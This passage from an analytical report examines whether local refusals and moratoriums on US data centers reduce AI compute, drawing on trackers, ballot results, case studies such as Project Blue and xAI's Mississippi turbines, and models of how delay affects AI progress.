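Miklian matched projects to restrictions by county, but most of the restrictions came from smaller governments. Of the 175 matches between a project and a restriction, 80 involve a city's rule and only 39 a county's. A city's moratorium doesn't apply to a data center ten miles outside the city limits, so some of the 110 projects probably never faced a restriction that covered them. Such mismatches would tend to hide a real effect. The 110 also include the exempt Nebius project in Independence. Leaving it out increases the gap to 8.8 points, though the interval still barely includes zero.

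Construction dates are also a problem. Miklian could establish them for only three of the 18 projects that started, and two of those had broken ground before the restriction, so the restriction could not have prevented them from starting.

Developers had canceled 22% of the projects that faced an early restriction, compared with 9% of the others, but the restrictions may not explain the difference. Of the 24 cancellations among restricted projects, ten came before the restriction and six in the same month, so the restriction clearly came first in only eight. In some places, public opposition may have ended the project before the council acted to prevent another one. Financing or a grid connection could also have failed while the council was still deciding.

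Only 15 of the projects that faced an early restriction have a full year of follow-up, so repeating the comparison in late 2027 should be much more informative.

### Claims that go further than the tables

Miklian overstates the results in several places in the abstract and introduction. The abstract describes a "strong proximity spillover effect", meaning that one county's restriction encourages its neighbors to adopt their own. Miklian tested this on neighboring counties where the same opposition group was active. The estimate was large, at 5.8 percentage points a month, but it is based on only five adoptions and has an interval of −1.2 to 12.7. In the body of the paper, Miklian calls the test inconclusive.

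Restrictions may well spread this way. In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio reported that Linn County had paused new data center applications. Seven weeks later, the city council in Waterloo, in another Iowa county, adopted its own pause. Residents had pressed for it after learning that the city had offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar. It's hard to tell whether the council was copying Linn County or responding to its own residents.

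The introduction also says restrictions within six months of an announcement are more likely to halt construction than later ones. The main comparison doesn't test this, because the 788 other projects include some that faced a later restriction and many that faced none. Changing the window to three, nine or twelve months produced gaps in the same direction, but all the intervals include zero. Early restrictions probably are more effective, since many pauses exempt projects under review, but these comparisons don't demonstrate it.

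Local news coverage seems to help residents take part in public meetings, but whether it changes the vote is unclear. In counties with at least three local outlets, journalists had reported on 60% of projects by the month they first appeared in Miklian's records, compared with 40% in counties with fewer. When reporters gave the date of a coming hearing or vote, readers typically had 12 days' notice, and residents took part in 11 of 15 such counties. Over the next five months, 11 of 82 counties with early coverage adopted a restriction, compared with 10 of 82 counties without it.

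### Counting the projects that opponents stopped

Several organizations track individual projects instead of restrictions, and their totals differ mainly because they count different things. Data Center Watch, an initiative of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) describes that quarter as a record. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports a lower total for the following quarter.

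Heatmap's *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) counts only projects that developers canceled after local opposition, based on press accounts, public records and company announcements. A third tracker, Relae, counts projects stopped by community pushback, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

| Tracker | What it counts | Period | Projects | Reported size |
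|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap | Canceled | 2025 | 25 | 4.7 gigawatts |
| Heatmap | Canceled | January–March 2026 | 20 | 3.5 gigawatts; $41.7 billion |
| Relae | Stopped | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion |

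If Data Center Watch and Heatmap were looking at roughly the same projects in early 2026, opponents had delayed nearly three-quarters of the 75 projects without getting them cancelled. Data Center Watch sells its project-level data, and its free summary doesn't separate blocked projects from delayed ones. A reader who sees "$130 billion blocked or delayed" could easily conclude that most of that investment has been cancelled.

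The rise in cancellations is clearer than the totals. Heatmap found two cancellations in 2023 and six in 2024, and Gizmodo reports that 21 of the 25 in 2025 came in the second half of the year. Relae counted 16 in the third quarter of 2026, more than double its count a year earlier. But opposition may not be stopping more projects every quarter. Data Center Watch's total fell by 40% between the first and second quarters of 2026, and Relae's 16 and Heatmap's 20 are not directly comparable because the two use different methods.

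Even counting cancellations requires judgment about what caused them. The largest project on Heatmap's list for early 2026 was Project Jarvis, a one-gigawatt, $13.5 billion campus near Port St. Lucie, Florida. The developers had promised to supply their own water and to set the buildings back far enough that drivers couldn't see them. They lost a county planning board vote in October 2025 but withdrew their application only in February, after Governor Ron DeSantis proposed AI regulation. Local opposition clearly hurt the project, but the state's plans may have led the developers to withdraw. The project accounts for almost a third of the investment in Heatmap's quarterly total.

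Of the 16 projects in Relae's figures, local governments formally denied seven, zoning bans stopped four, and developers withdrew five. Denials outnumbered bans even in a year when councils passed hundreds of moratoriums, which fits Miklian's evidence that moratoriums often don't affect the project that prompted them. Developers who withdraw may be avoiding a vote they expect to lose, so denials and the threat of denial together probably stop more projects than formal denials alone.

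All these numbers are small compared with the number of planned data centers, though estimates of that total also vary. Axios' *The data center fight is heating up. Here's how they work* (2026) reports about 3,000 under construction or planned across the country. An October Axios map based on data from Data Center Map shows 720. Heatmap's 20 cancellations in a quarter would be less than 1% of the larger figure and almost 3% of the smaller one. Data Center Watch says the projects disrupted in its second quarter made up more than half of the large ones it began tracking, but a group that searches for disputes is likely to find contested projects first.

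### The November 2026 ballot measures

Votes show a much clearer rejection of data centers than project counts do. Three tallies of the vote results are in circulation, and reconciling them is easier than it looks.

- Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 41 local measures on November 3, of which 40 went against data centers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects in general, including data centers.
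- Ballotpedia, the source that Greenwood cites, counts every local vote in 2026 up to November 4. The restrictive side won 46 of those 47, so if Harwood is again the exception, it also won all six votes held earlier in the year.
- Miklian counts 42 questions on November 3 and says the restrictive side won all of them. This list covers only questions specifically about data centers, which would leave out Harwood.

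Without Harwood, Miklian's list still has two more questions than Trapnell's 40, so the lists must differ on a few others. Miklian and Trapnell may have counted multiple questions in one town differently, since Wilmington, Ohio, voted on four rezonings. These differences do not affect the conclusion.

Miklian's abstract is misleading in saying that voters rejected "all 42 data center proposals", because 29 of the 42 questions were proposals to restrict data centers, which voters approved. On the other 13, voters refused to permit or endorse development. Ten of the 42 questions were advisory and therefore nonbinding.

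Support for the restrictive side ranged from 60% to 88%, with a median of 77%, and party made little difference. Of the 38 places that Miklian could match to the 2024 presidential results, 29 had voted Republican. The restriction won 80% support in Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump took 77% of the two-party vote, and 82% in Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris took 65%.

Only some of these votes will stop a specific project. Six binding questions concerned land-use permissions or development deals, including the four on Wilmington's reportedly defunct deal. The other 26 binding measures imposed bans, pauses or conditions, and many will mostly affect future applicants. One Wisconsin measure, for example, requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million.

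The most consequential vote may have been in Piqua, Ohio, a city of 20,000 where Meta plans a data center of up to 1.4 gigawatts. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that residents approved an outright ban and recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project. If the ban stops Meta, it will remove more planned capacity than the loss of Project Jarvis did. Whether it does could depend on how far Meta's permits had got before the vote, a question already in court over Trenton's new limit. The recall will probably worry officials elsewhere whatever happens to the project.

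Ohio had 21 of the measures on Trapnell's list, and several towns banned data centers above 25 megawatts. Activists wanted a constitutional amendment to extend that limit statewide but failed to get it on the ballot (Kuo, 2026, *Data Centers Are Becoming A Big Problem For Big Tech—And Trump*). In August, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion in lease and power payments for an OpenAI campus in rural Ohio. The plans include 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired power, more than the combined demand of every project on Heatmap's list of cancellations from January 2025 to March 2026.

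### New York's order and Maine's veto

A state can pause far more capacity at once than a town can. In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul issued Executive Order 62, the first statewide moratorium, which pauses for one year state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. A project that size will almost always need at least an air permit for its backup generators, so a developer could win local zoning approval and still be unable to build.

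The order gives the state time to write rules and doesn't permanently reject any project. State officials have already published new guidelines for data center development. According to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, Hochul can lift or extend the pause without the legislature, which had passed its own Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4.

Maine nearly acted first, and by statute. Its legislature passed a statewide pause, LD 307, on April 14, 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it ten days later, according to Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria*. Mills objected that the bill made no exception for a project with local support. The same objection could apply to New York's order, since local support makes no difference while the order is in effect.

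Stateside counts 14 states where legislators proposed a moratorium in 2026. The bills vary widely in which data centers they cover and how long they last. The Rockefeller Institute, a New York policy research group, lists one in South Carolina that would stop local governments from approving data centers of 5 megawatts or more until the legislature agrees on a framework for oversight. Vermont's bill would apply only to data centers of 100 megawatts or more, but would last until 2030. It would not stop a 60-megawatt data center, which Hochul's order would block in New York.

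Most governors and legislators have been reluctant to follow New York. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centers, but few state governments wanted to go as far.

### Why construction continues

Three days before the November election, Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, concluded that local opposition was creating "isolated bottlenecks" without stopping the wider boom. They cite a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the US industry may add more than 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027. Nearly half of that capacity is at an advanced stage of construction, and developers have signed leases worth $1 trillion to support the expansion. New York's order has delayed nearly one gigawatt, or about 2% of what the industry may add that year.

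Construction in the main US data center markets reached a record in the first half of 2026, according to the real estate firm CBRE (Vincent, 2026). Only 1.4% of the capacity in those markets was vacant, so companies had little spare space to use if a project was late. The credit rating agency Moody's expects six of the largest US data center companies to spend $785 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027 (Fortune, 2026).

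These figures are consistent with the rise in refusals. Hundreds of moratoriums can have little effect on current construction if most are in counties without a project and many of the rest exempt projects under review. Cancellations also remove less capacity than they seem to, because developers propose far more data centers than they can power, and some of those that opponents stopped would never have opened.

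A data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, so most of those opening in 2027 were approved before the wave of restrictions peaked in mid-2026. The 534 restrictions adopted that year could hardly have slowed projects already under construction. If the restrictions do reduce the supply of compute, the effect should start to appear in 2028, and the 2026 construction boom is weak evidence of how large it will be.

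Local opposition is only one of several causes of delay. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites an estimate by the data firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could be late, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment. Up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due that year showed no sign of construction in February. In New Mexico, opposition, permits and power supply have all delayed the $165 billion Project Jupiter, and the software company Oracle has taken steps to protect itself from the cost. A power shortage may delay a project for years whether or not its neighbors object, and the delay gives opponents time to organize.

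Texas could limit data center construction more than any town could. Its outgoing governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit that is adding months to grid connections, and on September 21 he told the state's environmental regulator to halt data center permits. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in November, campaigned for a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. One Texas site already under construction, Nexus Hubbard, is planned at 6.4 gigawatts, more than six times the capacity New York's order has delayed. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned US capacity.

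The effect of Hinojosa's moratorium would depend on whether it covered sites like Nexus Hubbard or, like most local pauses, only new applications. The legislative session that could pass the required laws ends in mid-2027, and the next regular session isn't until 2029. If legislators don't pass the laws in the first session, the pause could last much longer than most that towns have adopted.

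## Whether refused projects are built elsewhere

A refusal reduces the supply of compute only if nobody builds the same capacity somewhere else. The developer may abandon the project, in which case the capacity is lost, or build on the same site later, perhaps with a different design. It may move to a nearby town or county, which leaves the national supply almost unchanged but puts the noise and pollution beside other people. Or it may move abroad, where a different government will tax and regulate the data center. Counts of canceled projects don't distinguish between these outcomes, and cases often combine several of them.

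### Project Blue

In June 2025, Pima County, Arizona, voted to sell 290 acres near Tucson to Beale Infrastructure, the developer of a data center campus called Project Blue. The site was outside the city, and Beale wanted Tucson to annex it and supply it with water. In a presentation, the City of Tucson (2025) put the campus's demand at 440 acre-feet a year in its initial phase and 1,910 in total, about 1.8% of what the city's customers already used. Beale planned to use drinking water for two years and then switch to treated wastewater, which required about 18 miles of new pipeline.

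Hundreds of residents attended meetings about the project, many to oppose it. In August the council voted 7–0 to end the annexation talks, according to AZ Luminaria (2025). But the council could refuse only annexation and city water. It had no power over land outside the city limits, so the developer, Beale, kept the site. The Arizona Daily Star reported that Beale told the county it would instead use a closed-loop system cooled by air.

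The new design got through the remaining approvals. In December 2025 the Arizona Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator, approved an agreement for Tucson Electric Power to supply the campus. But Amazon Web Services, the planned operator, withdrew after the switch to air cooling, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025), and Beale had to look for another customer.

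Beale had also told Axios that the cooling loop wouldn't connect to the local water system. The next month, the state approved two wells on the site that can pump up to a combined 96.5 acre-feet a year. Beale's assurance was accurate because private wells aren't part of the city's system, but it didn't mean that the campus would use no local water.

The wells are limited to about 5% of the original demand, so the council's refusal saved a lot of water. It did much less for residents who objected to the campus's electricity use or didn't want a data center at all. The project would have counted as blocked in August 2025, but crews have since cleared the land and drilled the wells, and Beale says it could finish the first phase by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*).

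Pima County is considering zoning rules on data centers' cooling, noise and distance from neighbors, with a decision due in December 2026 (Cree, 2026, *Pima County ponders tougher data center rules*). The rules will probably come too late to change a campus already under construction.

### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

As evidence that local refusals don't work, the AI Now Institute cites a project that moved across the state line after meeting opposition in Memphis. If it means xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the example is weaker evidence than it seems. Local officials approved xAI's turbines in Memphis, and its data centers there are still running. Only the power plant for its expansion moved to Mississippi.

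xAI opened its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, in a former Electrolux factory and ran it partly on temporary gas turbines. In early 2025 it applied for a permit for 15 permanent turbines. Four months later, flights by the Southern Environmental Law Center found 35 turbines on the site, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. The county health department approved the 15 that July. A lawyer at the center said that the temporary machines disappeared from Memphis around the time similar ones appeared in Southaven, Mississippi, just over the border. They supply Colossus 2, which is on the Tennessee side.

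Opposition and the threat of a lawsuit may have encouraged xAI to put the turbines in Mississippi, but the rules there were also easier. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator told xAI that it needed no air permit because each turbine sat on a trailer and would stay less than 12 months. Federal rules seem to contradict this. They define a stationary turbine as one that doesn't propel itself while working, even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability", according to Rozier's *Elon Musk’s xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers*. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency warned that exempting such machines could leave them with no emission standards, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*.

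The number of temporary turbines grew from 27 in January to 46 in May and 69 by July. Together they could generate about 1,775 megawatts, as much as some of Mississippi's largest power plants.

The NAACP sued in April. According to its complaint, 27 turbines could release some 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a later allegation of more than 5,000 tons. The figure probably rose because the fleet had grown. Both figures are estimates of potential emissions, and nobody has measured the actual emissions. One neighbor, Taylor Logsdon, put up air monitors and found that fine particles exceeded the federal daily standard about a third of the time over four months, but the monitors couldn't show how much came from the plant.

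The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side in June, and the Defense Department called the data center critical to national security, according to DiGangi (2026), in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*. On October 19, Judge Debra Brown rejected the government's attempt to end the case, and on October 30 she rejected xAI's. She held that the turbines aren't exempt as "mobile sources" and that Mississippi's view doesn't bind the court, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't shut down any turbines.

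Even if xAI loses in court, it might lose less money than it would have by waiting for a permit. The NAACP wants penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, which would come to about $8.6 million a day if the court treated each of the 69 turbines as a separate violation. Anthropic, another AI company, has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, or about $41 million a day, for computing at Colossus 1 and 2. An order to stop the turbines would therefore worry xAI much more than a fine.

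xAI also has a permit for 41 permanent turbines in Southaven, which opponents have appealed. LaTricea Adams, who leads one of the groups behind the appeal, objects that Memphis breathes the same air but "was never given a seat at the table", according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Groups appeal air permit for xAI’s personal power plant in North Mississippi* (2026). In October 2026 the Memphis council paused data center approvals for 135 days after a longer moratorium failed on a 6–6 tie, as West Kentucky Star's *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review* reports. The pause doesn't apply to a power plant in another state.

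### Pauses in Singapore, the Netherlands and Dublin

Singapore is the clearest case of data centers moving abroad. The government stopped approving new data centers in 2019, and by 2020 the existing ones used about 7% of the country's electricity. It reopened applications in 2022, but only for a small pilot in which companies competed on energy efficiency and economic benefits. In 2023, it awarded about 80 megawatts of capacity to four applicants. It has since planned at least 300 megawatts more, with further growth for companies that bring clean power.

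Much of the demand went across the strait to Johor, in Malaysia. The state had almost no data centers in 2021 but had hundreds of megawatts in operation by 2025. Cheap land and power would have drawn some developers there even without the pause. Johor then became more selective too, turning down about 30% of applications in 2024, partly to protect its water and electricity supplies.

In the Netherlands, Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer stopped new data centers for about a year from July 2019. When they allowed them again, they set designated zones, limits on total power and efficiency standards. In February 2022, after a dispute over a campus that Meta planned in Zeewolde, the national government paused permits for hyperscale sites, which it defined as those above 70 megawatts and 10 hectares. Meta dropped the plan that year. National rules now generally confine new hyperscale sites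 to two areas in the north of the country.

It's hard to say where the capacity planned for Zeewolde went. Meta announced a data center in Talavera de la Reina, Spain, in March 2022, shortly before it suspended the Dutch project, so the Spanish one was probably not a replacement.

Ireland's grid operator, EirGrid, in effect stopped offering new connections to data centers around Dublin around the start of 2022 and expected the pause to last until 2028. Companies that already had contracts kept expanding, and data centers' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024. Some developers tried to get around the limit by connecting to the gas network and generating their own power. Under terms the energy regulator set in December 2025, a new data center must provide generation or storage to match its demand, on site or nearby, and eventually cover 80% of its yearly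 use with additional Irish renewable power.

All three pauses mostly restricted new projects and let existing data centers grow. Building then resumed on stricter terms. The pauses were harder to avoid than a US county's moratorium, since a developer refused in Singapore could build only in another country.

### What a year's delay costs

In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modeled what makes a location attractive to AI companies. They estimated the value of the same 100-megawatt data center in ten countries over a 12-year life, accounting for chips, construction, power, taxes and revenue. It would be worth about $10 billion in the United States. The most important factor that governments could influence was "time to power", meaning how soon the chips start running.

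| Change to a 100-megawatt US data center | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opens three months late | $178 million |
| Opens one year late | $543 million |
| Opens 18 months late | $877 million |
| Electricity costs double | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Delay costs so much because the site could earn nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the capital cost and sell for similar prices everywhere, so cheap land and labor make little difference. The model depends on many uncertain assumptions, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues trust its trends more than its exact figures.

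The model helps explain why Beale changed Project Blue's cooling instead of leaving. Suppose air cooling used 10% more electricity, the top of the range found in Nevada. The extra power would cost the modeled data center about $44 million over its life, a quarter of the cost of a three-month delay. A developer that already has land and a power agreement therefore has a strong reason to offer concessions before starting again elsewhere.

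The cost of delay suggests that towns could ask developers for more. A year-long delay at a 100-megawatt site costs about $45 million a month, so the $20.25 million that developers promised Lancaster, Pennsylvania, is worth less than two weeks of delay at one such site. A town that can actually refuse a project could charge a high price for quick and reliable approval.

The model is less useful for measuring how local opposition affects each country. Its timelines start once a project has approval, so they leave out the planning and land-permit stage, when many local governments refuse projects. The timelines are about 22 months for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 for the United States and 42 for Germany.

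### Limits on moving abroad

In the main version of the model, a data center in the UAE is worth about 3.5% more than one in the United States. If US projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. But that assumes a delay to the typical US project, and a developer refused by a single county can usually find another American site without taking on the risks of a foreign one. Refusals would have to slow construction across much of the country before many companies had good reason to leave.

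US export controls also limit where refused projects can move. The United States has required licenses to send advanced AI chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia since 2023, though close allies face fewer restrictions. In November 2025 it approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips for one company in each country. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, had an estimated 100,000 similar chips drawing more than 200 megawatts, so 35,000 would draw about 70 megawatts. Replacing several gigawatts of refused American projects there would require far larger approvals, which the US government could withhold.

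War has made the Gulf riskier. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. The main version of the Carnegie model leaves out the war. With a six-month delay and higher construction and insurance costs, the UAE falls 1.7% behind the United States, or 7.8% behind in a longer war.

Those estimates may understate the cost of building in the Gulf. They assume war insurance costs 0.5% or 1% of the investment each year, but one estimate put the price after the fighting began at $5 million for $100 million of cover. A developer paying anything close to that every year would lose much more than the model predicts. Lenders may also hesitate to finance a building that an enemy has threatened to bomb.

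Gulf governments can override local opposition, which is part of their appeal to developers. Most of the other likely destinations are democracies, where people can object as they have in the United States. A First Nation is already challenging the Wonder Valley project in Canada, and a Chilean court sent Google back to redesign its cooling. Phillips-Robins and colleagues hope that spreading construction among allies will reduce the backlash, because no country would carry the whole burden. That could work if each country had fewer projects than its people would tolerate, but developers could also face the same opposition in more countries.

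### An estimate for 8.2 gigawatts

From January 2025 to March 2026, the projects Heatmap counted as canceled after local opposition totaled 8.2 gigawatts. If developers built three-quarters of that capacity elsewhere, one year later than planned, about 6 gigawatts would be delayed and about 2 gigawatts would be lost. The delay would amount to about 6 gigawatt-years, where one gigawatt-year is a gigawatt of capacity missing for a year.

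| Share rebuilt | Capacity lost | Delay, if rebuilt one year late | Delay, if rebuilt two years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1 gigawatts | 4.1 gigawatt-years | 8.2 gigawatt-years |
| 75% | 2.1 gigawatts | 6.2 gigawatt-years | 12.3 gigawatt-years |
| 90% | 0.8 gigawatts | 7.4 gigawatt-years | 14.8 gigawatt-years |

At first, more computing is lost to the one-year delay than to the 2 gigawatts of abandoned capacity. The delay ends when the replacements open, but the abandoned capacity stays missing, and after three years it has reduced total computing by as much as the delay did. Even so, 2 gigawatts is only about 4% of the 50 gigawatts that the US industry may add in 2027.

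The three-quarters figure is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real share. The estimate also assumes that every canceled project would otherwise have opened on time. If only half would have, the loss falls to about 1 gigawatt and the delay to about 3 gigawatt-years. The effect on AI could be smaller still if chips are scarcer than buildings, because a company could install the chips meant for a refused site in another data center.

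To measure what share of canceled projects are built elsewhere, researchers would have to follow each project's customer and look for a replacement. They would need the dates of new land purchases, leases, permit applications and power requests, and the date the replacement started running. Utilities and companies hold much of this information, and nondisclosure agreements and generic company names make it hard to connect one site to another.

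Researchers can't tell from timing alone whether a new project replaces a refused one. Developers sometimes propose the same data center in several towns at once, so a project that seems to have moved may have been under consideration at both sites from the start. Researchers would also have to check whether the company had always planned to build a data center at each site, because in that case the refusal left it with one fewer data center and the second isn't a replacement.

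### Who receives moved projects

Nobody has traced enough moves to establish whether refused projects generally end up in poorer or less organized places. New data centers tend to go to areas with fewer homes and lower incomes, but most don't replace refused ones. Migoya (2026) reports in *SpaceX proposes massive data center in Southern Arizona* that since Tucson's vote, the debate has spread to Marana, Sahuarita and Cochise County, where SpaceX has proposed what would be the state's largest data center. There's no evidence that SpaceX's project is a refused one that moved, though it could easily be mistaken for one.

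The neighborhoods around Colossus 1 are mostly Black and have lived beside heavy industry for decades. KeShaun Pearson, who leads Memphis Community Against Pollution, says companies treat such communities as "the path of least resistance". xAI wanted a vacant factory with power infrastructure nearby, which gave it another reason to choose the site. But industrial land is often next to poorer neighborhoods, so a company looking only for power lines can end up there without considering how well residents might resist.

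Southaven gets some of the benefits as well as the pollution. Its mayor expected more than 100 jobs and about $60 million in extra revenue for the city, county and schools. Alderman George Payne told Scientific American that it is hard for any community "to just say no". Those gains may not help Logsdon, who lives near the turbines in a house that cost $79,000. Logsdon doubts the family could afford to move.

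Opposition in Southaven was also organized. More than 300 people came to the state's hearing on the permanent turbines, and every speaker opposed them. But residents had no vote on the air permit, which a state board approved at a meeting nearly three hours away.

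## Whether local refusals make frontier AI easier to govern

Most people who oppose a data center want to protect their water, quiet or electricity bills, but some campaigners hope that enough refusals would also help governments control frontier AI. Refusals might slow AI progress, give the public leverage to win national rules, or force companies to disclose more about what they are building. They could also make AI harder to govern by leaving computing power with the few companies that already have it or by pushing new data centers to places with weaker oversight.

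### Why regulators look to compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) made the standard case for compute governance. Of the three inputs to AI, data and algorithms are hard for governments to control because they are easy to copy, but compute depends on chips, which are physical objects. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of power, which makes it hard to hide. A government can keep chips from a company it doesn't trust and measure how much computing a company does. Only a few firms design the chips, make them or supply the most advanced manufacturing equipment, so a government can regulate the whole industry through a handful of suppliers.

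Proposals based on this include an international registry of chips, required reports on large training runs, and a rule that several parties must approve risky training runs. Sastry and colleagues also warn that such controls could invade privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing.

The physical part of this argument still holds. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports that relatively few large data centers contain the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to be able to ban training above a set amount of compute and to move large clusters of chips into monitored data centers. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on only a few. Preventing a company from training a dangerous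 model is therefore much easier than controlling every copy afterwards.

The main weakness of compute governance is that better algorithms keep reducing the compute a given capability requires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists other ways around a limit on training. A developer can let a model reason for longer, train a small model to imitate a large one, or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute.

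This has already weakened the thresholds in state law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which impose safety duties on frontier AI developers, both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. But Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25. A law that counts the operations in one training run may therefore miss an important model, even if the government knows where every data center is.

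### How long a hardware slowdown would delay AI

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability and estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level falls about sixfold a year. If the hardware available for training grows fourfold a year, effective training compute grows 24-fold. The fourfold figure is an assumption, but it roughly fits their results. Frontier models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, and better algorithms account for about 0.3 of that. By their equation, the rest would require about 4.5 times as much training compute each year.

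Suppose local refusals cut hardware growth from fourfold to threefold. Combined growth falls from 24 to 18 times a year. If *a* is the yearly gain from algorithms, *h* the original hardware growth and *s* the slower growth, then a level of AI that would have arrived after *T* years arrives late by

delay = *T* × [ln(*a* × *h*) ÷ ln(*a* × *s*) − 1]

With *a* = 6, *h* = 4, *s* = 3 and *T* = 1, the delay is 0.1 years, or about 1.2 months. The estimate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' full range is from no gain to fiftyfold a year.

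| Yearly gain from algorithms | Hardware growth falls from fourfold to | Delay after one year | Delay after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Threefold | 3.1 months | 9.4 months |
| Sixfold | Threefold | 1.2 months | 3.6 months |
| Fiftyfold | Threefold | 0.7 months | 2.1 months |
| Sixfold | No growth | 9.3 months | 28 months |

Local refusals have had a much smaller effect than this. Slowing growth from fourfold to threefold would require eliminating a third of the world's new AI capacity. By a rough estimate, the projects canceled between January 2025 and March 2026 led to a permanent loss of 2 gigawatts, or about 4% of what the United States may add in 2027. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, so the loss is about 3% of the world's additions. By the same formula, a loss of that size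 would leave AI less than three days behind after a year. If developers never replaced any of the 8.2 gigawatts they canceled, the delay would be about 11 days.

Frontier developers could also protect themselves from a shortage of data centers by outbidding other users. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so the shortage would then mostly affect businesses that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

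Any delay might also take years to appear. *What's going on with AI progress and trends*, a forum post from May 2025, contains a guess that AI progress would slow two or three years after compute growth did. The local restrictions adopted in 2026 should start to affect the supply of compute in 2028, so if that guess is right, they would affect AI progress around 2030.

### If better algorithms also need compute

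The formula assumes that algorithms would improve just as quickly with less hardware. That is probably wrong, because researchers need hardware to run the experiments that test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that AI labs often devote a large part of their compute to experiments, and that a shortage could hold back algorithmic progress. A hardware slowdown would then reduce both *a* and *s*.

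In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. If hardware grows threefold instead of fourfold a year, a lab has 25% less research compute after one year, and its algorithms are then improving about 12% more slowly. The shortage gets worse every year. Including the slower algorithmic progress raises the delay from 1.2 to about 1.8 months after one year, and from 3.6 to about 9.5 months after three. This assumes that labs do the same amount of research work and need steadily more compute to keep improving algorithms sixfold a year.

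It is not known how far researchers can make up for missing compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fitted two models to data from AI companies and got opposite answers. Researchers could largely make up for missing compute in one model, but hardly at all in the other, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments.

Case studies don't settle the question either. Barnett, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cataloged 36 innovations behind two leading models and concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the compute needed for the innovations that took significant resources doubled each year. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million on more powerful chips for a comparable model. But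 DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at large scale, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, calls this pattern common, so a company short of hardware may get less from the ideas it already has.

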